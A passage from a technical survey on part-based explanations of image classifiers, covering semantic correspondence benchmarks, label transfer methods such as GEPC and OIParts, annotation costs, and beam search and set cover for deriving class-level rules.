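| DINOv2, most similar vector | 2023 | none | 53.9% |
| Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 | 2023 | captions | 59.9% |
| CleanDIFT with pose alignment | 2025 | captions | 65.4% |
| CleanDIFT with pose alignment and Déjà Vu | 2026 | captions | 66.5% |
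| DIY-SC | 2025 | weak, from 3D shape | 71.6% |
| Jamais Vu | 2025 | keypoints and depth maps | 82.5% |
| GeoAware-SC | 2024 | keypoints | 83.2% |
| MARCO | 2026 | keypoints and object masks | 87.2% |

MARCO's lead may be smaller than it appears in the table. Wang ran the released version of GeoAware-SC and got 85.6%, the same as its developers reported. MARCO's comparison also leaves out two other methods from 2026, *SimpleMatch* and *Diffusion Trajectory Modeling for Semantic Correspondence*.

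The 66.5% for CleanDIFT with Déjà Vu includes the effect of pose alignment, which mirrors one of the photographs if that makes the two objects match better. Mirroring makes a left eye look like a right eye, so it helps to know which keypoints form left-right pairs. When Wang tried a simple form of pose alignment with DINOv3, the score rose from 61.1% to 63.9% with a list of these pairs but fell to 55.6% without one. The success of pose alignment may therefore depend partly on information that an unlabelled collection does not provide.

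### Confusing left and right

Many of the remaining errors are left-right swaps, such as matching one cat's left eye to another cat's right eye. By Wang's count, these swaps make up 32.0% of DINOv2's errors on SPair-71k and 25.9% of MARCO's. Because MARCO makes far fewer errors overall, swaps affect only about 3% of all its keypoints, compared with about 14% for DINOv2.

Wang also tested whether the features distinguish left from right, separately from the search for the part. For each keypoint, Wang compared its feature vector with those of the correct part and its mirror partner in the other photograph, and counted how often the correct part was more similar. Guessing would give 50%. The last column covers only cases where the mirror partner is on the same side of its object's box as the original part and the correct part is not. This often happens when the second animal faces the other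 way.

| Features | All cases | Position favours the wrong part |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 53.7% | 49.9% |
| DINOv2 | 58.6% | 33.6% |
| DINOv3 | 64.9% | 36.1% |
| GeoAware-SC | 90.6% | 81.6% |
| MARCO | 91.4% | 84.6% |

DINOv2 and DINOv3 do worse than guessing in the last column, so their features seem to reflect the part's position in the picture as well as its identity. Wang isolated the component of each feature vector that reverses when the photograph is mirrored. For DINOv2, using this component alone gave the correct part in 70.7% of all cases, but in only 3.0% of those where five different measures of position all favoured the wrong part. The overall figure may therefore overstate how well the component distinguishes left from right.

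MARCO's better result depends on its last trained layers, which enlarge the feature maps. The features before those layers give the right answer in 36.1% of the cases where position is misleading, and the features after them in 84.6%. The features of ResNet-50, a common type of classifier to explain, hardly distinguish left from right. This matters for naming parts only if the vocabulary has separate names for left and right, as CUB's does.

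### Repeated parts and different viewpoints

The front and rear wheels of a car look almost the same, so comparing features often cannot determine which wheel is which. Im, Liu and Hong (2026), in *Shape-of-You*, use distances within each object to decide. They estimate 3D coordinates for each photograph with a pretrained network and choose 64 pairs of confidently matched points as anchors. If $D^A$ and $D^B$ are the 3D distances within the two objects, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the two points of anchor pair $k$, the geometric cost of matching point $i$ to point $j$ is

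$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|D^A(i,a_k) - D^B(j,b_k)\big|$$

Suppose the anchors are a headlight and a tail light, and the first car's front wheel is 1 metre from the headlight and 3 metres from the tail light. The second car's front wheel is 1.2 and 3.2 metres from its headlight and tail light, an average difference of 0.2 metres. Its rear wheel is 3.1 and 1.1 metres from them, an average difference of 2.0 metres. The front wheel is therefore a much closer match. Turning the car would not change these distances.

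Im and colleagues combine this cost with feature similarity and use the resulting matches to train a small network. Adding the distances improved the accuracy of the matches by 2.3 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the category. However, mirroring an object leaves all the distances within it unchanged, so if the anchors swap left and right, swapped matches will still look consistent. The rule also suits rigid objects better than animals, because a bird's wing tip moves away from its body when the wing opens. *Gromov Wasserstein Optimal Transport for Semantic Correspondences* makes the similar point that because vehicles do not bend, they benefit from a strong rule that neighbouring points should move together.

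Zhang and colleagues check a match by reversing it. If the front wheel of car A matches a wheel of car B, the program looks for the point on car A that is most similar to that wheel. It then subtracts a penalty from the original similarity $s$ in proportion to the distance $r$ between this point and the starting point:

$$R = s - \lambda r$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.005, a match with a similarity of 0.80 that returns 10 grid positions away from its starting point scores 0.75. A match with a similarity of 0.78 that returns 1 position away scores 0.775 and ranks higher.

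The gradual penalty raised one method's score from 69.8% to 71.2% per keypoint. Rejecting every match that did not return exactly to its starting point gained only 0.3 points. An exact return was poor evidence of a correct match, because it was about as common for wrong matches (24.6%) as for right ones (24.5%). The largest gains were for televisions, potted plants and chairs, which have repeated parts in clearly different places. Scores for birds and horses fell slightly, because a match that swaps left and right can also return to its starting point.

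Zhang and colleagues argue that choosing among matches is now a bigger problem than the features. With combined diffusion and DINOv2 features, the most similar position was correct for 64.5% of keypoints, but one of the 30 most similar was correct for 94.9%. The second figure is partly due to chance, since 30 random points in a square box around the object would include a correct one about 60% of the time. The argument still holds at half the tolerance, where random points would succeed about 21% of the time and one of the 30 most similar positions was correct for 89.2% of keypoints. Choosing the right candidate remains hard, since the reverse check moved the correct position to first place in only 7.1% of the cases where it was among the candidates but not already ranked first.

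Large changes of viewpoint make even parts that occur only once harder to match. Hyperpixel Flow's score on SPair-71k was 35.6% for image pairs with similar viewpoints, 20.3% for moderate differences and 15.5% for large ones. A large difference in size also lowered the score, from 33.0% to 15.8%.

### Hidden parts and parts that nobody marked

A program that always chooses the most similar position will find a match for a tail even if the second bird's tail is behind a branch. An explanation that uses this match could list a tail for a photograph that does not show one. PCK does not count the false match as an error, because it includes only keypoints visible in both photographs.

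Im and colleagues reduce this problem by letting some points remain unmatched. Their method chooses all matches together and adds a penalty for each point left out, so a hidden tail stays unmatched if every available match would add a larger penalty. Requiring a fixed minimum similarity would be simpler, but someone would have to choose the minimum, and a wing might still be similar enough to the tail to exceed it.

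Training on keypoints can make a network good at the marked points but worse everywhere else. SPair-U tests this by adding about four new keypoints per category to the SPair-71k photographs. In the MARCO paper, GeoAware-SC scores 83.2% on the original keypoints but only 56.9% on the new ones. Combined diffusion and DINOv2 features score 59.4% on the new ones without keypoint training.

MARCO does better, with 67.5%. During training it looks for points that match in both directions, divides the object into triangles between them, and assumes that everything inside a triangle moves with its corners. It keeps a region of these extra matches only if a marked keypoint confirms it. Without this step, its score on new keypoints drops to 41.8%, below the 54.9% that DINOv2 scores before any of this training.

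Even MARCO's advantage can disappear for parts far from its training data. On 68 facial landmarks absent from that data, it scored 87.5% and DIFT scored 87.3%. An explanation may need to name parts that no benchmark keypoint covers, such as the crown or chest, so MARCO's 87.2% on SPair-71k probably overstates how well it would find them.

### Whose features should an explanation use?

Matching can use the features of the classifier being explained or those of another network. *Beyond Local Explanations* recommends the classifier's own features, with another pretrained network as a fallback. The choice affects how accurate the part names are and what we can infer from them about the classifier.

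The classifier's own features show which regions it represents in similar ways. If its feature vectors for a heron's beak and a sparrow's beak are similar, the shared label "beak" describes a similarity that its later layers can use. DINOv2 might match the two beaks even if the classifier represents them quite differently. The explanation "the classifier relies on beaks" would then combine two unrelated kinds of evidence under one name. DINOv2 also has its own biases, such as a dependence on a part's position.

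This argument is weaker than it looks, because matching uses the features differently from the classifier. Hyperpixel Flow chooses layers by how well they match keypoints, and for SPair-71k it includes the first layer. Cosine similarity compares whole feature vectors, whereas the classifier gives some features much more weight than others. Two regions can therefore match well because of features that hardly affect the class score.

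The argument for using another network to name parts is that a part name describes the photograph. Whether the region affects the score can be tested separately, by covering parts of the photograph and running the classifier again. This test uses the classifier being explained, whichever network supplied the names. The names should therefore be as accurate as possible, and modern features match parts far better than the classifier layers used in 2019.

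Matching parts with another network can also expose mistakes that the classifier's own features would hide. Suppose a classifier represents twigs and beaks almost identically. Covering tests on 100 photographs show that it relies on a thin, pale region, which is a beak in 70 photographs and a twig in 30. Matching with the classifier's own features might label all 100 regions "beak", and the explanation would look sensible. A more accurate matcher would label 70 "beak" and 30 "background", revealing that the classifier also relies on something other than beaks. The experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues described earlier shows that such confusion can happen. Tiny changes to the pixels made a prototype for a bird's head match another bird's stomach.

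*Beyond Local Explanations* presents its method as suitable for classifiers whose internals are secret, but matching parts with the classifier's own features requires access to those internals. If a commercial product returns only scores, the matching has to use another network's features. Rathore and Tadepalli tested their matching with features from ResNet-101 but explained ResNet-50, DenseNet and VGG19, so their test does not show how well those classifiers' own features would match parts.

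The most accurate matcher seems the better choice for naming regions, provided that someone checks its names against a sample of human labels. But an analyst who wants to claim that the classifier itself represents all beaks similarly has to examine the classifier's own features. Matching the same sample with both the matcher's features and the classifier's requires little extra labelling. Where the two sets of matches disagree, a person can check the photograph to see whether the region is a beak or a twig.

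## Spreading part labels from a few annotated images to many

A correspondence between two photographs saves annotation work when one of them already has labels. If a person has outlined one flicker's beak, and a program matches a point inside that outline to a point on a second flicker, the program can label the second point "beak" too. This copying is called label transfer. The photographs that people annotate are called gallery images, and the unlabelled ones that receive the copied labels are called query images. The work saved depends on how many gallery images each class needs and how many of the copied labels are wrong.

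### Earlier forms of label transfer

Label transfer was first used for whole scenes. Liu, Yuen and Torralba (2009), in *Nonparametric Scene Parsing*, labelled every pixel of a photograph as sky, building, road or one of 30 other categories, without training a model for any of them. Their system retrieved similar photographs from an annotated database and aligned them with the query image using SIFT Flow. It then chose each pixel's category based on the labels in the best-aligned photographs and where each category usually appears, so sky was more likely near the top.

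The system needed 2,488 fully annotated photographs to label 200 others, so it reduced the training needed but not the annotation. Later work kept its division into retrieval, alignment and transfer. *Nonparametric Scene Parsing via Label Transfer*, a longer version of the paper from 2011, points out that each step can use any suitable algorithm. One successor, SuperParsing, labelled whole superpixels instead of single pixels, according to *Scene Parsing with Integration of Parametric and Non-parametric Models* (2016).

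Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, needed only three annotations of a part. Their method splits each filter's responses, which often mix several parts with background noise, into patterns and keeps those that stay in a stable position relative to patterns in the layer above. If $\mu_V$ and $\mu_{V'}$ are the usual positions of a pattern and a related pattern in the higher layer, and the higher one appears at $p_{V'}$ in a new image, the method expects the lower one near

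$$p_{V'} + (\mu_V - \mu_{V'})$$

Suppose a head pattern is usually at (50, 40) and a beak pattern at (40, 42). If the head appears at (120, 80) in a new photograph, the beak should be near (110, 82). The method treats a response near that point as the beak and one far from it as noise. The patterns and the links between them form the explanatory graph, and building it requires no part labels.

To name a part, Zhang and colleagues drew a box around it in three images and selected the patterns that corresponded to it. They tested this on animal heads. The table gives the average distance between predicted and true positions, normalised for size, so lower is better.

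| Collection | Explanatory graph | Same method, patterns found with part labels | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 0.086 | 0.092 | 0.233 |
| 30 kinds of animal from ImageNet | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| 6 kinds of animal from PASCAL-Part | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.244 |

Using part labels to find the patterns did not improve the results. All methods received the same three part annotations, but they could also use a box around every animal in the category, so they had far more labelling than three boxes. The networks had also learned only to separate one kind of animal from background images. A network that distinguishes 200 bird species may represent heads differently, and Zhang and colleagues did not test other parts, such as tails or feet.

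### Copying names from the most similar photograph

Rathore and Tadepalli use label transfer to explain classifiers. Their method, GEPC (Global Explanations via Part Correspondence), names the regions that matter to a classifier, so that rules for a whole class can refer to parts. They and Bhavan Vasu describe a close relative of it in *Beyond Local Explanations*. Both versions transfer labels in five steps:

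1. Select 15% of the images in each class and outline their parts by hand. For birds, the labels are head, wings, tail, beak, eye, foot, chest and background.
2. For each remaining image, find the most similar gallery image of the same class.
3. Cut the query image into superpixels with SLIC. *Beyond Local Explanations* uses 60 per image.
4. Match the centre of each superpixel to a point in the gallery image with Hyperpixel Flow.
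5. Give the whole superpixel the part name found at that point.

Retrieval matters because Hyperpixel Flow works much better on birds seen from similar viewpoints. *Beyond Local Explanations* compares images by their activations in the last convolutional layer, after multiplying each activation by its gradient and setting negative gradients to zero:

$$\hat{A}_k(p) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(p)}\right) A_k(p)$$

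It then joins all the weighted feature maps into one vector per image and picks the gallery image with the highest cosine similarity. The vector keeps a separate entry for each position, so two birds match well only if similar features are in similar places.

For example, suppose a layer has two feature maps, one for heads and one for leaves, each with a left and a right position. The query shows a head on the left and leaves on both sides, with activations (3, 0) and (4, 4). The first gallery image has the head on the left and no leaves: (3, 0) and (0, 0). The second has the same leaves as the query but the head on the right: (0, 3) and (4, 4). Without weighting, the similarities are 0.47 and 0.78, so the program picks the second image, whose bird faces the wrong way. If leaves lower the class score, their gradient is negative and the weighting removes them. The similarities become 1 and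 0, and the program picks the first image, whose bird has the correct pose.

The weighting removes only what doesn't raise the score. If a classifier recognises albatrosses partly by the sea, retrieval will favour photographs with similar water, even if the bird's pose differs. In networks with the simple head described at the beginning, the gradient is also the same at every position of a feature map, so the weighting can favour some feature maps over others but not the bird's position over the rest of the image.

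Copying one name to each superpixel causes other errors. With 60 superpixels, each covers on average 1.7% of the image, far more than most birds' eyes do. A superpixel that includes both the eye and the feathers around it gets the name that matches the superpixel's centre, and the centre of a crescent-shaped superpixel can lie outside it. If the gallery bird's tail is hidden, no superpixel in the query image can get the name "tail", even if the tail is clearly visible there.

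Thai and colleagues' method for 3D objects addresses some of these problems. It matches several points inside each outline that the Segment Anything Model draws, then takes a vote weighted towards closer matches. If each point were right 80% of the time and errors were independent, a plain majority of three would be right 90% of the time. Points in the same region tend to fail together, so the real gain is probably smaller. The method also searches the whole annotated database for each point's best match, so a tail hidden in one image can be found in another.

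### What annotating 15% costs

For CUB, 15% of the 11,788 photographs is about 1,770, or 9 per species. For Stanford Cars, which has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models, 15% is about 2,430, or 12 per model. At the earlier estimate of 5.3 minutes per image, annotating only these photographs would take 156 hours instead of 1,040 for CUB, and 215 hours instead of 1,430 for Stanford Cars. At 12 dollars an hour, the CUB masks would cost about 1,900 dollars. The time per image may be too low, because it comes from a collection with about four part masks per image, while Rathore and Tadepalli's bird labels include seven parts.

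The project page *GEPC* (2024) states that the method reduces annotation effort by 85%. This is true only if nobody checks the transferred labels. Drawing masks by hand for another 500 photographs, to measure how often the transferred labels are right, would take about 44 hours. The bird labels would then take 200 hours in total, a reduction of 81%.

A gallery shared by all species could reduce the labelling needed even further, since a heron's wing in flight may match a stork's well. Retrieval would then have to find birds in similar poses across species, and neither paper tests this.

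### How accurate the copied names are

Rathore and Tadepalli measured accuracy on PartImageNet, where hand-drawn masks already exist. Using features from ResNet-101, the method named 84.28% of segments correctly on average over 158 classes. They list results for six of them:

| Class | Segments named correctly |
|---|---|
| Sports car | 95.0% |
| Kite (the bird) | 91.9% |
| Minibus | 90.9% |
| Airliner | 90.3% |
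| Yawl (a sailing boat) | 86.8% |
| Walker hound | 84.1% |

These six average 89.8%, and only the hound is below the overall average, so accuracy appears higher on them than on the other 152 classes. Accuracy on CUB birds and Stanford Cars could be quite different, and neither paper reports it. PartImageNet's five bird parts do not include the beak, eye or chest, which are small or have unclear edges. The paper gives the 15% share only for CUB and Stanford Cars, and does not report the gallery size for the PartImageNet test.

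It also doesn't say whether the 84.28% includes background segments. If it does, accuracy on the object itself could be much lower. Suppose 40 of an image's 60 segments show background, and the method names 95% of those correctly. It would then need to name only 63% of the 20 object segments correctly to reach 84.28% overall. If half the segments were background, it would need 74%.

Older work on label transfer shows how much common, easy labels can raise an average. *Sample and Filter* (2015) labelled 73.6% of pixels correctly in one test on the same collection of outdoor scenes that Liu and colleagues had used. Its accuracy averaged over categories was only 22.2%, because rare categories count as much as sky in that average. Large parts can also raise overall accuracy, even when the background is excluded. If 16 of the 20 segments on a car show its body, a program that labels every segment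 "body" is right 80% of the time and never finds a wheel. Accuracy for each part would reveal this, but Rathore and Tadepalli report only one figure per class.

### From single segments to whole explanations

An explanation usually contains several named segments, and any of the names can be wrong. If each name is right 84.28% of the time and errors are independent, all the names are right in 60% of three-segment explanations ($0.8428^3$) and 43% of five-segment ones.

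The errors are not independent, because all the names in a query image come from the same gallery image. If retrieval picks a bird in the wrong pose, most of the matches may fail together. Suppose retrieval works for 80% of photographs, in which 95% of names are right, and fails for the rest, in which 41.4% are right. The overall accuracy is still 84.28%, but all three names are now right in

$$0.8 \times 0.95^3 + 0.2 \times 0.414^3 = 0.70$$

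or 70% of cases. When accuracy varies between photographs but errors within each photograph are independent, the result is always higher than 60%.

However, both calculations assume that the segments in an explanation are as easy to name as the average segment. A classifier is more likely to rely on a head or a beak than on a patch of sky. If accuracy on the object itself is 63%, as in the first background example, and errors are independent, three names are all correct in only 25% of cases.

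Some wrong names also leave the explanation unchanged. Each explanation is reduced to a list of different parts, so three segments labelled "head", "head" and "wing" become {head, wing}. If the second head segment is mistakenly named "wing", the list stays the same. How often this happens depends on how many segments show the same part, so accuracy per segment doesn't measure how many explanations are right. PartImageNet has all the labels needed to measure that. One could compute each explanation's list twice, once with the copied names and once with the hand-drawn labels, and count how often the two lists agree.

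Systematic errors harm a global explanation more than random ones. If 10% of chests get a different wrong name each time, the errors are spread over many lists. But if every chest is named "wing", every rule for the class that should mention the chest mentions the wing instead. These rules can still apply to new photographs, because chests are mislabelled there in the same way, so the high coverage reported in *Beyond Local Explanations* is not evidence that the names are correct.

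### Would a smaller gallery do?

Neither paper compares 15% with any other share. Rathore and Tadepalli selected their gallery images at random, while *Beyond Local Explanations* selected them "to maximize viewpoints". The second approach should need fewer images, because another photograph in a pose already in the gallery adds little.

Suppose each species appears in four equally common poses, and transfer works well only if the gallery includes the query bird's pose. With $n$ gallery images chosen at random, the chance of this is $1 - (3/4)^n$, which is 58% with 3 images, 92% with 9 and over 99% with 18. Someone who chose one image per pose would need only 4. For all 200 species, that is 800 images and about 71 hours of work, less than half the time for the 15% gallery. Real birds have more than four poses, some of them rare, so more images would be needed, but each added image should still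 help less than the one before.

This would be easy to test on PartImageNet, whose images already have part masks. Researchers could hide most of the masks, run the transfer with 1, 3, 9 or 20 gallery images per class, and plot the accuracy. The choice of 15% worked well enough to produce rules, but there is no evidence yet that it is either necessary or sufficient.

### Methods that need one labelled image

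Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot In-context Part Segmentation*, reduce the gallery to a single image per kind of object. Their method, OIParts, combines features from DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion and needs no further training. It compares each position $i$ in the query image with every position $j$ in the labelled image. The score for a part is a weighted average of the labels there:

$$M_q(i) = \sum_j a_{ij}\,M_r(j), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\cos(u_i, v_j)/\beta}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\cos(u_i, v_{j'})/\beta}}$$

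where $M_r(j)$ is 1 if position $j$ belongs to the part and 0 otherwise, $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the feature vectors, and a small $\beta$ gives nearly all the weight to the closest matches. If 70% of the weight for a position falls on the wheel and 30% on the body, the position counts as wheel. GEPC, by contrast, uses only one match per superpixel.

For each part, OIParts also selects the features that vary little within the part and little outside it. A feature that is 0 everywhere would meet this criterion without helping to distinguish the part, so the method chooses the number of features by how well they separate the part from the rest of the labelled image. The selection helps only slightly. On cars, it raised average overlap with the human masks (IoU) from 61.0% to 62.5%, and sharpening the edges afterwards increased it to 65.2%.

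The final averages were 65.2% for cars, 66.9% for horses and 72.0% for faces. Horse heads reached 73.0%, but legs only 50.7%. Car bodies reached 77.7% and number plates 57.2%. Background is only one of the labels in each average. Without it, the car average would still be 64.0%, so easy background does not explain these results.

An IoU of 65% can mean that 79% of the pixels a program marks are right. If a wheel covers 100 pixels and the program marks 100 pixels, 79 of them correctly, the IoU is 79/121, or 65%. GEPC's 84% and OIParts's 65% don't show that GEPC names parts more accurately, because nobody has tested the two on the same images with the same measure.

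Accuracy still depends on which image is labelled. Dai and colleagues tried eight labelled images on 20 query images and found that accuracy varied less than with SLiMe, an earlier method that trains on its one labelled image. Training on so little data can work very badly. A small classifier trained on the features of one labelled face had an average IoU of 45.4%, compared with 67.9% for matching with selected features.

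Labelling one photograph of each CUB species would take about 18 hours. Labelling a single bird to stand for every species would take five minutes, but a bird in profile would probably be a poor match for birds seen from the front or in flight. The tests covered many car models and horse breeds, which suggests that not every species needs its own example.

### Segmenters that take clicks or words

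Promptable segmenters such as the Segment Anything Model draw a mask around whatever a user points to but do not name it, so several methods use an annotated example to decide where to point. *One-Shot Adaptive Segmentation For Scientific Images* (2026) compares the DINOv3 features of new images with those of one labelled image to find similar regions, then passes their locations to the segmenter. The same approach should work for parts of everyday objects, such as a bird's beak, but the paper applies it to structures in scientific images instead.

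Further evidence comes from 3D objects, where *SegGraph* (2025) starts with segments from the Segment Anything Model and learns part names from a few labelled shapes. Across 45 categories, its average IoU was more than six points higher than the best earlier method's, and it scored highest in 32 of them. Its remaining errors often involve segments that could belong to more than one part, which sharper outlines do not fix.

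Text prompts could remove the need for a gallery, since the user would only need to type a part's name, such as "beak". *PCA-Seg* (2026) uses part names to find parts in photographs from PASCAL-Part and ADE20K. On ADE20K it improved modestly on an earlier method, PartCATSeg, scoring just under two points higher.

Finding parts from text in 3D scenes is still unreliable. In *Segment Any 3D-Part in a Scene from a Sentence* (2025), average precision was between 10.8% and 17.8%, depending on which image model interpreted the text, when a predicted mask had to overlap the true one by at least 50%. With a minimum overlap of 25%, it was between 24.2% and 35.3%, so many of the failures were masks in roughly the right place with the wrong extent. Scenes contain many objects and small parts, so a photograph of a single bird should be much easier. *UniPart* (2026) still describes 3D methods as limited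 in handling new part names.

Words can also be ambiguous. Thai and colleagues point out that a driver divides a car into steering wheel and pedals, while a factory worker divides it into frame, bumper and windshield. They found that methods that take text input do poorly on very fine parts. An outlined example can show whether "head" includes the beak, which is unclear from the word alone.

The table lists what each approach needs from the user. The methods were evaluated with different measures and on different images, so the results cannot be used to rank them.

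| Method | Labels the user provides | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 boxes per part, and a box around every object | heads of CUB birds | average error of 0.086 |
| GEPC (Rathore and Tadepalli) | masks on 15% of CUB and car images; share not stated for the test | 158 PartImageNet classes | 84.3% of segments correct |
| OIParts (Dai and colleagues) | masks on 1 image per kind of object | cars, horses, faces | IoU of 65.2%, 66.9% and 72.0% |
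| Text prompts (*Segment Any 3D-Part in a Scene from a Sentence*) | part names | 3D scenes | average precision of 10.8–17.8% |

OIParts, or a similar method, seems the best starting point for a new collection of bird photographs, using a few labelled birds in different poses. Its features match parts far better than the classifier features GEPC uses, and annotating a bird in a new pose takes only a few minutes. Even when the labels come from text prompts, a hand-annotated sample is needed to measure how often the region labelled "beak" is a beak.

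## Combining explanations of single images into rules for a class

Once the regions of each photograph have names, tests that cover some of the regions can show which ones the classifier relies on. A program can then condense the findings from every photograph of a class into a short list of rules, such as "head and wing, or beak and tail".

### Finding regions that are enough on their own

A minimal sufficient explanation is a set of image regions that keeps the model's score near its original value when the rest is blurred, and from which no region can be dropped. If $x_S$ is the image $x$ with everything outside the set $S$ blurred, then $S$ is sufficient for class $c$ when

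$$s_c(x_S) \ge \tau\, s_c(x)$$

and minimal when no smaller set inside $S$ is also sufficient. One image can have several such explanations, of different sizes.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divide each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.9. Rathore and Tadepalli use the same threshold in GEPC, but with superpixels. *Beyond Local Explanations* and *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) both raise the threshold to 0.95 and reveal whole named parts or objects at a time.

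An image with 60 superpixels has more than $10^{18}$ possible sets, so no program can try them all. Beam search tries only the promising ones. The version that Vasu and colleagues use has five steps:

1. Start with a fully blurred image.
2. Reveal each region on its own and record the class score.
3. Store every set that reaches the threshold. Of the others, keep only the few with the highest scores. Their number is the beam width.
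4. Extend each of these sets by one more region, in every possible way, and repeat step 3 until no sets are left to extend.
5. Delete any stored set that contains a smaller sufficient set.

Suppose a photograph of a flicker scores 0.80 and has four regions. The head alone scores 0.60, the wing 0.40, the tail 0.20 and a twig 0.05. With a beam width of 2, the search continues with the head and the wing. Head and wing together score 0.78, head and tail 0.73, head and twig 0.61, and the other pairs less. If $\tau$ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, and both {head, wing} and {head, tail} are explanations. If $\tau$ is 0.95, the threshold is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and only {head, wing} passes. The search then extends {head, tail}. If adding the twig raises the score to 0.77, the second explanation becomes {head, tail, twig}, so a slightly stricter threshold adds background to the explanation.

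Shitole and colleagues ran their searches on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For about 80% of the images, ten or fewer of the 49 patches were enough to explain the image. Ten patches chosen by their Grad-CAM values explained only about 50% of the images. With the widest beam, the search found an average of 1.87 explanations per image that had no patch in common, and 4.51 if two explanations could share one patch. The first average is hard to reconcile with another table in the paper, in which 79% of images have exactly one such explanation.

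Beam search can miss explanations. A tail and a foot might be sufficient together, but if each scores poorly alone, the search drops both in the first round. Vasu and colleagues prove that the search finds every minimal explanation if the beam is wide enough and revealing more of an image never lowers the score. The second condition doesn't always hold in their results. For one network, a single explanation kept 102.9% of the original score on average, so hiding the rest of the image must have raised the score in some cases.

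A single image can also have too many explanations to list. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves, using a stricter definition in which the hidden features may take any value, that one input with $n$ features can have $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ minimal sufficient sets. For 49 patches, that would be about 63 trillion.

The network's prediction can change even when the blurred image keeps most of the original class score. Vasu and colleagues compare raw class scores, before they are converted into probabilities. Suppose the flicker scores 10 on the original image and another woodpecker scores 9.8. If the scores fall to 9.5 and 9.7 on the blurred image, the explanation passes the 95% test, although the network would predict the other woodpecker.

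### From regions to rules

The next step replaces each region with its part name. A bee-eater explanation made of several superpixels becomes a set such as {head, wing, beak}, which can recur across images. Errors in transferred labels also enter the explanations at this step.

*Global Explanations for Image Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Vasu and Tadepalli, 2024) used an early version of this idea. It summarised the sets of objects that mattered in a scene with singular value decomposition, a technique related to PCA. The later papers instead use greedy set cover, which picks the set that explains the most images, removes those images, and repeats until every image is covered. The table shows this for ten invented photographs of flickers.

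| Set of parts | Photographs it explains | New in round 1 | New in round 2 | New in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {head} | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | | |
| {beak, wing} | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 2 | |
| {tail, wing} | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| {chest, eye} | 4, 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The program picks {head} first. Three sets tie in the second round, and it takes the first on the list, {beak, wing}. In the third round it picks {tail, wing}, which covers the last two photographs. The result has three rules, although {beak, wing} and {tail, wing} alone would have covered all ten photographs.

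Finding the shortest list is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. But the greedy list can't be arbitrarily long. If $m$ rules can cover all $N$ images, then in every round at least one of them covers $1/m$ or more of the images that remain, and the greedy choice covers at least as many. After $t$ rounds, the number of uncovered images is therefore at most

$$N\left(1-\tfrac{1}{m}\right)^t \le N e^{-t/m}$$

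This falls below 1 once $t$ exceeds $m \ln N$, so the list has at most about $m \ln N$ rules. In the example, $2 \ln 10$ is 4.6, so the list has at most five rules.

A photograph needs every part in one of the sets, but any one set is enough, so the list reads as "A and B, or C and D". With $\land$ for "and" and $\lor$ for "or", the example becomes

$$\text{head} \;\lor\; (\text{beak} \land \text{wing}) \;\lor\; (\text{tail} \land \text{wing})$$

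Logicians call this a monotone disjunctive normal form. "Monotone" means the formula never uses "not", so it cannot express that a network relied on the absence of a red crown.

The formula is a tally of findings, not a test to apply to new photographs. In ordinary logic, "bed, or bed and wall" is the same as "bed". But Vasu and colleagues' formula for bedrooms lists {bed} with 26% of the images and {bed, wall} with another 25%, because in the second group the bed alone was not enough to maintain the classifier's score.

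The percentages also depend on how images are counted. Rathore and Tadepalli count each test image only towards the first rule that covers it. In the flicker example, {head} would get 60% and the other two rules 20% each, although each of those two explains half of the photographs. Measuring how often beaks matter therefore requires counting all the explanations, including those for images that an earlier rule already covers.

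### How well the rules cover new photographs

*Beyond Local Explanations* derives rules from training images and measures their coverage on test images to check whether the rules apply beyond the images they came from. A test image is covered if at least one of its explanations matches a rule. The table gives the paper's average coverage per class, with the standard deviation between classes in brackets.

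| Images | VGG19 | ResNet101 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 98.5% (1.7) | 99.3% (1.3) | 97.2% (3.3) |
| CUB birds | 56.7% (12.0) | 59.2% (11.2) | 58.3% (12.4) |
| ADE20K scenes | 48.5% (25.9) | 53.5% (25.3) | 52.1% (27.5) |

The paper attributes the low figure for scenes to their variety. Beds that look different all have the label "bed", and there are 150 object names, compared with nine part names each for birds and cars. It also argues that car parts are rigid and so look more alike across photographs, which would explain why cars have the highest coverage and the smallest differences between classes.

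Some of these differences between classes would arise by chance. If the rules had the same underlying coverage of 59.2% for every bird species, and each species had 29 test photographs, measured coverage would still vary between species with a standard deviation of about 9 points, not far below the reported 11.2. For cars, with an average of 41 test photographs per model, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which accounts for all of the reported spread.

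Average coverage also doesn't show how individual rules perform. For kitchens, the rule {background, cabinet, wall} covered 15% of the training images but only 3% of the test images. For the 2012 Aston Martin Virage Coupe, 17 rules covered every training and test photograph. A car model has only about 42 training photographs on average, so this is roughly one rule for every two or three of them, though the paper presents the result as a success.

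Misclassified images also lower coverage. In the kitchen example, the uncovered test images are those that ResNet101 misclassified. If a network classified only 80% of bird photographs correctly and the others all counted as uncovered, coverage could not exceed 80%, and 59.2% would mean that the rules fitted 74% of the photographs it got right. The paper doesn't report the networks' accuracy, so one can't tell how much of the missing coverage comes from misclassification and how much from rules that don't fit. If misclassified car photographs also counted as uncovered, ResNet101 would have had to classify at least 99.3% of them correctly. That seems too high for 196 car models, which are often similar, so the coverage figure for cars may leave out misclassified images.

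### High coverage without information

Rathore and Tadepalli's rules are not surrogate models, because the same rule can hold for several classes. In the extreme case, the single rule {head} would cover every photograph of 200 species without distinguishing any of them, so rules with 100% coverage may not show what separates one class from another.

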